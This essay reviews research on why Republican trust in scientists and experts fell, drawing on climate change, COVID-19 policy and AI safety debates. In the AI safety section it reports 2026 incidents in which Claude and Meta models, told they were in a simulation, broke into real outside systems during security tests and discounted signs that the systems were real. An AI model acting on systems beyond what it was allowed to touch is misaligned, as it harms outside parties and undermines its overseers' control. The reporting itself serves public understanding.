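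This last result suggests a different version of the theory, in which Republicans reacted against Democratic politicians more than they followed their own. To test it, Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls to build a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one from 1986. They compared both with a computer analysis of politicians' messages in the news, and found that skepticism tracked Democrats' messages more closely than Republicans'. They think many Republican voters noticed that Democratic leaders had prominently taken up the issue and moved the other way in response. An experiment with 3,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, provided further evidence that such cues can cause skepticism. In an earlier study, the two researchers had found little open skepticism in news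 coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that paid dissenters reached voters mainly through the mainstream press.

If Merkley and Stecula are right, party leaders still moved the voters, but industry money mattered much less, and the leaders who did the most to polarize the issue may have been those trying to help the scientists. But their data cannot establish who started the dispute. The quarterly series begins six years after the House hearings of 1995, and the annual one has only 29 data points. Democratic politicians may also have spoken up because Republicans in Congress were attacking the science. Republican voters could have heard attacks on the science from their own side on talk radio or other outlets that a study of mainstream news would miss.

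### Climate change compared with evolution

A comparison with evolution, which many conservatives also reject, removes some of this uncertainty. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, asked whether conservatives who followed the news were more skeptical than those who did not. On climate change they were, and attention to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts. It made no difference to their views on evolution, so conservatives' doubts about evolution apparently don't depend on what politicians say.

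Attentive people differ from others in many ways, so Tesler also looked at times and places where leaders sent different signals. In the 1990s, before the media presented warming as a partisan issue, conservatives who paid attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country in his comparison where political interest significantly predicted both conservatives' doubts and liberals' belief. His national survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that a similar shift in Congress on evolution would not reduce Americans' skepticism of evolution.

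The finding about the 1990s is the best evidence for the view that leaders moved first. If the most engaged conservatives had trusted the scientists so recently, conservative ideology alone cannot explain the doubts of the 2000s. The comparison with evolution also shows that leaders' power is limited, as Levendusky's results on abortion did.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The pandemic allows a tighter test of timing, because early on leaders had had only weeks to influence anyone and experts had not yet made most of their disputed decisions. Jon Green and colleagues, in *Elusive consensus* (2020), studied what members of Congress wrote on Twitter about the virus between mid-January and the end of March 2020. They measured polarization by how often a computer model could correctly predict the writer's party from a message. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed the threat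 to public health and to workers, while Republicans put more weight on China and on businesses. Polarization peaked in mid-February, weeks before any governor closed a state's schools.

Ordinary Americans had divided along party lines by late March. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in the week after Trump declared a national emergency. Republicans were less worried than Democrats and less likely to report following CDC advice such as washing their hands and avoiding contact. Party predicted people's behavior and attitudes more consistently than anything else the survey measured. The survey came before the CDC reversed its advice on masks and before the long arguments over schools and vaccine mandates, so resentment of those decisions cannot explain the result. Where Democrats and Republicans lived might explain some of it,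 since the virus reached big cities first.

This order of events supports the view that party leaders changed how voters behaved, but it is weaker evidence that they changed whom voters trusted. Most Republicans still had confidence in scientists in April 2020, so many were evidently ignoring some health advice while still trusting the people who gave it. Their confidence fell later, when politicians were attacking the experts and the experts were making their most disputed decisions. The effects of the two cannot be separated using the early surveys.

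The pandemic has no clear counterpart to the oil industry's plan. A free-market think tank, the American Institute for Economic Research, hosted the meeting that produced the Great Barrington Declaration, but that was in October 2020, when the parties had already been divided for more than six months. AI investors, however, have since paid for campaigns against regulation of their own industry.

### Solution aversion

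Cues from party leaders explain when Republican voters changed their minds better than they explain what those voters came to believe. The leaders could have told their supporters that warming was real and that nuclear power or new technology would solve it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed that denial was more attractive because of what they called solution aversion, the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy.

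Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports an experiment on whether people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another regulation, while others evaluated a free-market measure such as innovative green technology. Afterwards, 22 percent of the Republicans who had read about regulation expected temperatures to rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 percent of those who had read about a free-market measure. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

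Liberals reacted in the same way when they opposed the remedy. In another experiment, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins if the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay concluded that people deny facts that threaten their ideology, and that neither party is especially hostile to science.

A difference of 33 points is very large for one paragraph of text to produce, and there is good reason to doubt its size. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. Only some were Republicans, and the researchers divided those between the two policies, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people at most.

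Later results are mixed. Graham Dixon and colleagues found that conservatives became more accepting of climate change when they read about free-market solutions, according to an interview with Dixon by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In another experiment, described by its author in 2016 on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Republicans read a call for action that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. Their opposition seems to have hardened, even though some of them were told that a former Republican congressman had written it. A related idea is that appeals to patriotism and other conservative values win conservatives over. Voit and colleagues repeated the original work on this idea in 2026, and *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records the attempt as a failure.

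The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Campbell and Kay. A megastudy compares many treatments in a single experiment, and this one gave 13,544 Americans one of the ten most-cited kinds of climate message. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but no message increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties. If changing the remedy could move Republicans by anything like 33 points, at least some messages designed for conservatives should have worked far better on them than on Democrats. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Voelkel compared a short message to one session of physical therapy rather than to surgery that fixes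 the problem for good.

Solution aversion therefore probably has a real but small effect in any one encounter. The effect could still add up to a great deal over twenty years in which conservatives heard about warming mostly together with taxes, treaties and regulation. Even then, voters need someone to tell them what the remedy is and who proposed it. In survey experiments on the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan that combined climate measures with social programs, endorsements from politicians in people's own party changed their support for the plan, but information about its cost had little effect.

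### Britain from 2008 to 2025

In Britain, by comparison, conservative leaders sided with climate scientists for decades. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister and a chemist by training, warned the Royal Society about global warming in 1988. Twenty years later the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. A Labour government had introduced the bill, but the Conservatives under David Cameron had campaigned for such a law. The act set a binding target for cutting emissions by 2050 and created the Climate Change Committee, a panel of experts that advises on the emissions limit for each five-year period and reports to Parliament on progress. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the target to net zero.

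Conservative voters in those years were still somewhat more skeptical than Labour voters, even though the parties' leaders agreed. The gap was far smaller than the American one, as the theory of elite cues predicts. British companies such as BP and Shell had much the same interest in delay as American ones, but no major British party was willing to make their case. This suggests that industry interests are not enough to turn voters against experts unless politicians take them up.

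On October 2, 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if the party returned to government. Badenoch accepted that climate change was real but objected to the cost of the targets. May and the Confederation of British Industry, the country's main business lobby, condemned the promise. The Conservatives are still in opposition and the act is still in force. But a major party had turned against a law that gives experts a formal role, without disputing the science and even though organized business mostly opposed repeal.

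Badenoch's promise also looks more like a leader following voters than leading them. Conservative supporters had been becoming less supportive of net zero for some time, although most still accepted that people were changing the climate. Many had left for Reform UK, a party further to the right that opposed the target and had overtaken the Conservatives in national polls by the spring of 2025. If leaders shape opinion, Conservative voters' acceptance of the science should fall in the years after the promise, and fastest among those who follow politics closely. Because skeptical voters are leaving for Reform, only surveys that interview the same people repeatedly could test this.

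### When leaders follow their voters

In the United States, however, Republican voters had not yet turned against climate science when House Republicans held their 1995 hearings, so they cannot have pushed their leaders to oppose it. Activists and donors could have, and McCright and Dunlap themselves think activists on both sides drove the two parties' leaders apart. Politicians also respond to events. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members adapted what they said about climate change to the news.

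Later, voters also influenced party leaders. By the 2010 elections, McCright and Dunlap report, climate skepticism had become a litmus test for Republican candidates. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary that June by more than two to one. He had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout, so climate was not the only reason he lost, but other Republicans could conclude that taking his position on climate was politically risky.

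Such defeats make a partisan split hard to undo even after the original campaign has ended. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* reports an experiment in which corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest. After 2010, a Republican officeholder who made such a correction risked losing the next primary.

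## The view that experts lost trust through their own conduct

Macedo and Lee (2025), two political scientists at Princeton, accept in their book *In Covid's Wake* that party politics distorted the American response to the pandemic. But they mostly criticize scientists, health officials, journalists and academics, a group in which they include themselves. They argue that these people fell short of their own standards and that the public had good reason to trust them less.

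### The argument and its premises

A more general version of the argument comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which Pielke, a scholar of science policy, describes four roles that scientists can play in politics:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision makers.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular policy.
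- An honest broker lays out the available policies so that others can choose.

Pielke considers all four legitimate. He objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to report facts. He compares people in the path of a tornado with people debating abortion. Everyone facing the tornado wants to survive, so a good forecast is enough to decide what to do. More research won't settle the abortion debate, because the people in it want different things. Scientists who treat a conflict of values as if facts could settle it imply that their opponents are merely ignorant, which gives those opponents a reason to attack the science.

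An expert's role isn't always easy to identify. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* asks whether the IPCC tries to be an honest broker but slips into stealth advocacy, or plays several of these roles at once.

Applied to the pandemic, the argument runs as follows:

1. A decision such as closing schools weighs some people's losses against other people's gains, and a degree in epidemiology gives nobody special authority to do that weighing.
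2. Experts nevertheless presented such decisions as conclusions of science, with slogans like "follow the science".
3. They sounded more certain in public than the evidence allowed, and paid little attention to costs.
4. They treated critics as dangerous, so mistakes lasted longer than necessary.
5. People noticed, and trusted the experts less.

The last step is the hardest to establish. Experts can behave badly without losing anyone's trust, and can lose trust without behaving badly.

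Macedo bases the claim about certainty partly on plans written before the pandemic. In the Niskanen Center's *How Policymakers and Experts Failed the COVID test*, he says that 2019 reviews by the WHO and Johns Hopkins University found only weak evidence for masks, distancing and closures, and warned that closures would be very costly. But George W. Bush's administration had favored school closures in 2006, and the WHO conditionally recommended several of the measures for a severe flu pandemic despite the weak evidence. Experts in early 2020 therefore took one side of an existing disagreement, and many soon spoke as if there had never been one.

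### Masks

On February 29, 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote in the same tweet that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. A week later Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, said in a television interview that people had no reason to walk around in masks. The CDC reversed the advice on April 3, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

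At the time, trials of masks against influenza were small and inconclusive, and hospitals were short of masks. Officials could have said both. The shortage was a reason to save masks for nurses, but Adams instead claimed that masks did not work for anyone else.

Research since then supports neither his certainty nor that of many officials who later promoted masks. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask use from 13 to 42 percent reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. A 2023 review of trials by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that promoting masks probably made little difference, though Cochrane's editor-in-chief said it was wrong to read this as proof that masks don't work.

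Defenders of the officials say that advice should change as knowledge does. That explains the April reversal better than the February message. *Reflections and Revisionism*, a public-health law scholar's largely hostile review of *In Covid's Wake* in the *Michigan Law Review*, lists the early statements against masks among the experts' clear errors.

### School closures

In March 2020 officials had good reason to fear that schools would spread the virus, because children readily spread influenza. Macedo recounts in Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025) that planners under Bush had predicted that closing schools could by itself halve the peak death rate in a flu pandemic. By the summer, doctors knew that COVID-19 rarely killed children, and Denmark had reopened its primary schools without an obvious surge. In June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged school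 authorities to start from the goal of having students in classrooms. By Lee's count, nearly half of American public schools were still closed in March 2021.

A 2022 study of about two million students, by Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues, found that students fell further behind the longer their schools taught remotely. In high-poverty schools that stayed remote for most of the 2020–21 school year, students lost about half a year's normal progress in math.

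The benefit of longer closures and stay-at-home orders is much less certain. Macedo and Lee compared the 50 states and found no statistically significant link between these measures and fewer deaths before vaccines arrived, even after adjusting for the share of residents who were elderly, obese or uninsured. But a comparison of only 50 states could easily miss a real effect. The virus also struck New York and its neighbors before doctors knew how to treat it, which raised the death toll in states that then kept strict rules. A 2023 review by Britain's Royal Society concluded that distancing measures reduced transmission, though the results for schools varied.

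It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to experts. *Reflections and Revisionism* points out that many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, a sequence that many public-health experts criticized. Lee herself reports that a district's partisan leaning was the best predictor of whether its schools reopened, which suggests that local politics mattered more than expert advice. Still, Francis Collins, who ran the NIH during the pandemic, has supported the charge that experts ignored the downsides of restrictions. He said in 2023 that public-health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to avoiding disruption to people's lives.

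### The June 2020 letter on protests

In early June 2020, while many states still restricted gatherings, more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter about the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They refused to condemn the protests as a COVID-19 risk and called them "vital to the national public health". They added that this position did not extend to all gatherings, and in particular not to protests against stay-at-home orders, which they linked to white nationalism.

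Early evidence suggested that the virus spread less outdoors. Dhaval Dave and colleagues later studied more than 300 cities and found no sign that the protests had increased cases over the following weeks, partly because other residents stayed home more. This is a weak defense of the signers, because a virus spreads the same way at any outdoor protest, and evidence that the marches were fairly safe applied equally to the protests they had criticized. They had used their medical authority to support a moral distinction.

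Defenders reply that racism also shortens lives, that the signers recommended masks and distancing, and that no health agency issued the letter. The signers stated their values openly, so by Pielke's definitions they were closer to issue advocates than to stealth advocates. But people whom health officials had barred from funerals that spring could reasonably ask why their reasons for gathering had counted for less.

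### Vaccines and transmission

The main vaccine trials of 2020 measured whether people fell ill, not whether they infected others. By spring 2021, a CDC study of health workers and others had found that the vaccines prevented about 90 percent of infections, so experts could reasonably expect much less transmission. In March the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, went further and said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The agency qualified her statement within days. In July President Biden told an audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19.

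That same month the Delta variant caused hundreds of infections around Provincetown, Massachusetts, and about three quarters of the cases the CDC examined there were in fully vaccinated people. The vaccines protected even less well against infection with the Omicron variant, though their protection against severe illness lasted much better. Walensky's defenders can fairly say that she was nearly right about the variants common in March and that the virus then changed. But she had presented a large reduction in risk as a guarantee, and officials justified vaccine mandates partly by saying that vaccinated people protected others.

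Citing Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist who advised the government, Macedo also says that officials played down rare vaccine side effects in young men. He adds that scientific institutions obscured the fact that recovering from COVID-19 gives some immunity, apparently so that young people would wait for the vaccine. He calls such messages "noble lies" and thinks people see through them because they have other sources of information.

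### The treatment of the Great Barrington authors

Peterson (2025), in a sympathetic review of *In Covid's Wake*, writes that Collins and Fauci persuaded news outlets and social media platforms to ignore the three professors who wanted to shield the vulnerable and reopen everything else. Collins did call the professors "fringe" in an email, and even *Reflections and Revisionism* finds his and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate troubling.

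The larger claim about the platforms remains unproven. Twitter did put one of the three professors, Jay Bhattacharya, on a list that kept his posts from trending. He and others sued over federal pressure on social media companies, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials had likely caused the restrictions on their posts. The professors also had some attention from government, since they had met the health secretary.

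The critics' main objection, that nobody could isolate the vulnerable, was serious. *Reflections and Revisionism* cites an estimate that more than 176 million Americans had at least one condition that put them at high risk. More Americans also died of COVID-19 in the years after most restrictions ended than in 2020, so herd immunity was further away than the professors had suggested. On the other side, Macedo points to Sweden, which had lighter restrictions and high early death rates but ended up among the better performers in Europe. Many Swedes kept their distance voluntarily, though, so Sweden's record doesn't show what would have happened if Americans had resumed normal life.

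Collins and Fauci could have argued against the plan without questioning the standing of the three professors who proposed it. By calling them fringe despite their credentials, Collins treated a disagreement among experts as one between experts and cranks. Republicans later appointed two of the three to federal posts, and could present them as scientists the establishment had tried to silence.

### The hacked climate emails of 2009

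In November 2009, about three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers published more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at Britain's University of East Anglia. In the most quoted email, Phil Jones, the unit's director, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring data, not temperature. Some tree-ring series stopped tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the last decades of those series with thermometer data in a graph for the cover of a 1999 report.

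Other emails were harder to defend. Jones wrote about keeping two papers he considered poor out of an IPCC report. He also asked a colleague to delete emails about the IPCC's work after someone requested such correspondence under Britain's freedom of information law.

Several British and American inquiries followed. Muir Russell, a former civil servant who led the most detailed one, reported in July 2010 that the scientists' rigor and honesty were not in doubt. He also found that they had consistently failed to be open enough, and that the 1999 graph was misleading. The IPCC report had discussed the two papers after all. Critics objected that the university itself had commissioned Russell's inquiry. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records, gave them a better answer by reanalyzing the records with funding that came partly from a foundation of the oil billionaire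 Charles Koch. In 2011 his team reported about the same warming as earlier groups.

The emails therefore support the charge that scientists resisted scrutiny and hid an awkward detail, but they don't show that the main findings were wrong. Using national surveys from 2008 and 2010, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the affair had reduced trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Liberals could have read the same emails, so the scientists' conduct alone doesn't explain who lost trust.

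### The charge of overreach against AI safety

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves, in this case by burdening smaller rivals. Developers of open models, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it, had made related complaints since 2023. Because they could not control what strangers did with a model after its release, they opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They also argued that the harms were speculative, that computing power was a poor measure of danger, and that the rules would favor companies that could afford lawyers and testers.

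The complaint about speculation had some merit in 2023. Safety researchers warned that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, but some of their early demonstrations did not check how much a person could learn from the internet alone. When the RAND Corporation made that comparison in January 2024, teams with a chatbot did not produce measurably better attack plans than teams with only the internet. The researchers reply that they were worried about later models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

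The objection to computing thresholds has held up better. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones. Its published figures imply about 3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order. Supporters of the order can answer that the threshold only decided who had to report.

The evidence that leading AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors is mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licenses for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed or criticized the California bill, and Anthropic offered only cautious support after amendments. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly all startups.

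Events in 2026 made part of the dispute less hypothetical. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) reports a similar case.

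These incidents bear out the warning that a capable model can harm outsiders even when no user intends it, but not everything that safety researchers had said. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they are not examples of models deceiving people to escape control, and they provide no evidence about human extinction. The incidents also don't justify a particular computing threshold or limits on open models. The models belonged to large companies, and developers of open models can point out that careless testing by those companies caused the incidents.

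### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

Researchers can test whether people trust scientists less when the scientists take a public stand, though not whether more careful experts would have kept more trust in 2020. The test results seem to conflict.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post by him. The post had six versions, none openly partisan, which ranged from a report of new evidence to a call for a specific policy. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, written by one of the researchers, Wilson stayed credible even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants, and lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power.

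Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how a journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate affected trust in it. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 participants read that *Nature* had endorsed Biden, and the others read about the journal's new design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered ratings of how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, and reduced the share who asked to read its article on vaccines from 37 to 23 percent. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the message did not noticeably change participants' views of the candidates. Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement reacted most strongly, which suggests that they were responding to new information about the journal and not simply to a mention of politics.

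Endorsements can also alienate moderates. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants on journals' statements in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they appear partisan. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political issues, compared with 7 percent of other users. They also asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political posts. Respondents found strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible. Democrats trusted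 neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether scientists lose credibility when they protest. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil drilling. Trust in environmental scientists was about the same whether a scientist had joined the protest, had only endorsed it, or did not appear in the story. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, instead asked each participant to judge two scientists, one of them an activist. Participants rated the credibility of an activist's findings at 6.7 out of 10 if the activist had been arrested for blocking trains, compared with 8.2 for a colleague who only taught and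 did research. In a separate experiment, scientists who only attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent, but participants agreed with them just as much.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the scientists were asking for. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, ranks public statements on a scale from describing evidence to promoting political tactics, and expects the risk to increase toward the political end. Zhang points out that Kotcher's policy posts rank lower on this scale than an endorsement of a candidate. The topic also matters. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), nearly 1,000 Dutch people read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants, and found the author more credible when he urged them to do it.

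Thürmer and colleagues note that the drilling study did not include a non-activist scientist for comparison. In their own study, participants saw an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which probably made the difference more noticeable than it would be in ordinary life.

People may also hold institutions to a stricter standard than individuals. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke recalls asking Frank Press, who led the National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defense. Press answered that about 60 percent of the academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report as biased. The academy thus lost its usefulness to the government on missile defense before anyone measured public trust.

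Most of these researchers recorded reactions minutes after people had read a short text, so it is unclear how long the effects last. The effects on views of scientists in general are also small. In Zhang's experiment, the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Trump supporters who had not read about it still rated scientists 0.76 to 0.94 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. Many such episodes might add up to a gap of that size, but no experiment has tested this.

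### Whether trust fell before or after the conduct

For climate science, the timing is evidence against the view that experts' conduct started the decline. Republicans' belief that warming had begun was already falling by 2008, before Jones's emails became public. Their release may have worsened the steeper drop after 2008. For AI safety, no survey can settle the question because no pollster tracked trust in its researchers.

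The pandemic evidence is more balanced. Conservatives' confidence in science had been declining for decades. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that in 1974 they trusted science more than liberals and moderates did, and that by 2010 they trusted it least. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that the changes since 2020 continue this long-term polarization and are not a general collapse of trust. But a slow trend can't easily explain why Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 24 points between April 2020 and October 2023, the period when experts made most of the disputed judgments.

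Democrats' confidence, however, fell only slightly, even though they heard the same contradictory advice on masks and the same promises about vaccines, and often lived where schools stayed closed longest. If errors alone destroyed trust, Democratic parents in cities with closed schools should have been among the first to lose it. Macedo and Lee could answer that the experts' value judgments, such as those on church services or the June protests, mostly went against conservatives. That defense is plausible, but it makes the experts' mistakes less important than which side people thought the experts were on.

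Evidence from other countries also suggests that experts' conduct alone was not enough to lose the public's trust. Many governments closed schools, and several reversed their advice on masks. Yet *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, based on a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries still trusted scientists. The survey has no matching figures from before the pandemic, so trust may have fallen from a higher level.

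## The view that experts became identified with one party

Republicans might have come to distrust experts even without an industry campaign or a serious mistake by the experts. In *Polarized by Degrees*, the political scientists Grossmann and Hopkins trace the distrust to a change in who votes for each party. White Americans with college degrees have moved toward the Democrats and those without degrees toward the Republicans, which they call the diploma divide. Hopkins said in an interview with Grossmann that white voters without a degree had split about evenly between the parties 20 years earlier but now preferred Republicans by two to one (*How the diploma divide transformed American politics*, Grossmann, 2024). In 2024, less educated Latinos and Asian Americans also moved sharply toward the Republicans, according to Zingher (2026).

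Scientists, doctors and senior regulators nearly all have degrees, so this change put most of them on the Democratic side. American culture had also become more liberal since the 1980s, led by the graduates who run universities, news organizations, charities and large companies. Many people without degrees felt they were losing status under rules they had not chosen, and Republican politicians promised to speak for them. Someone who resents diversity training at work and climate lessons at their child's school may distrust the CDC before hearing what it recommends.

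Hopkins thinks educated people hold most of the influential jobs and institutions come to reflect their views. The process sustains itself, he thinks, because people who like expert-led government join the Democrats and people who distrust it join the Republicans. He rejects the conservative charge that activists planned to take over these institutions. He called COVID-19 and climate policy "harbingers" of other issues. If he is right, climate science, public health and AI safety all lost influence through the same political change.

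### Confidence in science since 1974

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. Gauchat analyzed 30,802 responses from 1974 to 2010. In 1974, 49 percent of conservatives and 48 percent of liberals had a great deal of confidence, according to *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)*. By 2010 the figures were 38 and 50 percent. A steady decline among conservatives fitted the data better than sudden drops when Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush became president. That pattern is more consistent with a slow social change than with a campaign against one scientific finding.

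But conservatives with college degrees lost confidence faster than those who had only finished high school, although graduates should have the least reason to resent other graduates. Gauchat suggests that educated conservatives know best which findings conflict with their ideology. Another possibility is that graduates who trusted science stopped calling themselves conservatives, leaving a more skeptical group. Each round of the survey interviewed different people, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

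Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) give the diploma divide more direct support in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*. They found that religious people, rural residents and people without degrees, among other groups, have trusted scientists less for over half a century. The parties' relative levels of trust reversed because some of these groups switched parties, above all the less educated and the more religious. Much of the party gap could therefore have opened without anyone changing their mind about scientists.

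Most of the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists during the pandemic, however, must have come from people who were already Republicans. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 61 percent in October 2023. For party switching alone to cause that fall, newcomers would have had to make up more than two thirds of the party by 2023, assuming that only half of them trusted scientists and that the people who left were typical Republicans.

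*Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) uses General Social Survey data through 2022 and adjusts for education and other factors. The gap in confidence in science between liberals and conservatives widened slowly from the 1990s and abruptly after 2018. Between 2016 and 2022, the estimated share with a great deal of confidence fell from 37 to 30 percent among conservatives and rose from 52 to 60 percent among liberals. Experts' mistakes can hardly explain the rise among liberals. It would make sense if confidence in science had become part of being a liberal, though praise for science from Democratic leaders could have had the same effect.

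The divide also extends beyond science, and a campaign by oil companies would not explain Republicans' lower confidence in education. In the 1970s, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the parties clearly differed only in their confidence in major companies and organized labor. Democrats now have more confidence than Republicans in science, education, medicine, the press and television, while Republicans have more in the military, organized religion and the Supreme Court.

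### Scientists' political donations

Republicans who think scientists favor the Democrats are right about the scientists who donate to politicians. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* (Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues, 2022) uses federal records that list donors' employers and, since 2002, their occupations.

| Donors | Earlier share of donations to Republicans | Later share |
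|---|---|---|
| College and university employees | About 40%, 1984 to 2000 | Under 10% by 2021 |
| Scientists and engineers at ten large energy companies | 50%, 2008 to 2012 | 10%, 2018 to 2020 |
| All employees of those companies | 60%, 1990 to 2000 | 30% in 2020 |

From 2016 onward, Republicans received about 5 percent of professors' donations, and about 2 percent at Ivy League universities. The Republican share also fell at Christian colleges. These are shares of money, so large donors count for more, and scientists who donate are probably more partisan than those who don't. In a 2009 Pew survey of scientists, 55 percent called themselves Democrats, 32 percent independents and 6 percent Republicans.

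Kaurov and colleagues argue that the Republican Party changed more than scientists did, and drove them away by attacking research on climate change and COVID-19. Naomi Oreskes, one of the team, co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, so this interpretation fits a case she had already made. The data still give it some support. Geologists and engineers at oil companies, who did not work among liberal professors, were still splitting their donations evenly between the parties in 2012. University employees' donations began to shift after 2000, five years after House Republicans held hearings on climate models.

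In Grossmann and Hopkins's account, each side's movement encourages the other's, so their argument doesn't depend on scientists having moved first. Republican voters could notice once scientists had moved, and the share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28 percent in 2009 to 42 percent in 2014. The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden suggests that such a perception reduces trust in scientists.

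### Research cited by each party

Voters' opinions matter less to an expert community if officials keep using its work. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), counted scientific references in 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two years.

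The parties also cited different research. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in both parties' documents, about half the share expected if party made no difference. Two think tanks on opposite sides published papers on the minimum wage that together cited 62 studies, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited research on who gains from a higher wage, and the other cited research on lost jobs.

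Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals. Of the Democrats, 96 percent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of the Republicans. In both parties, these professionals trusted scientists more than their party's likely voters did.

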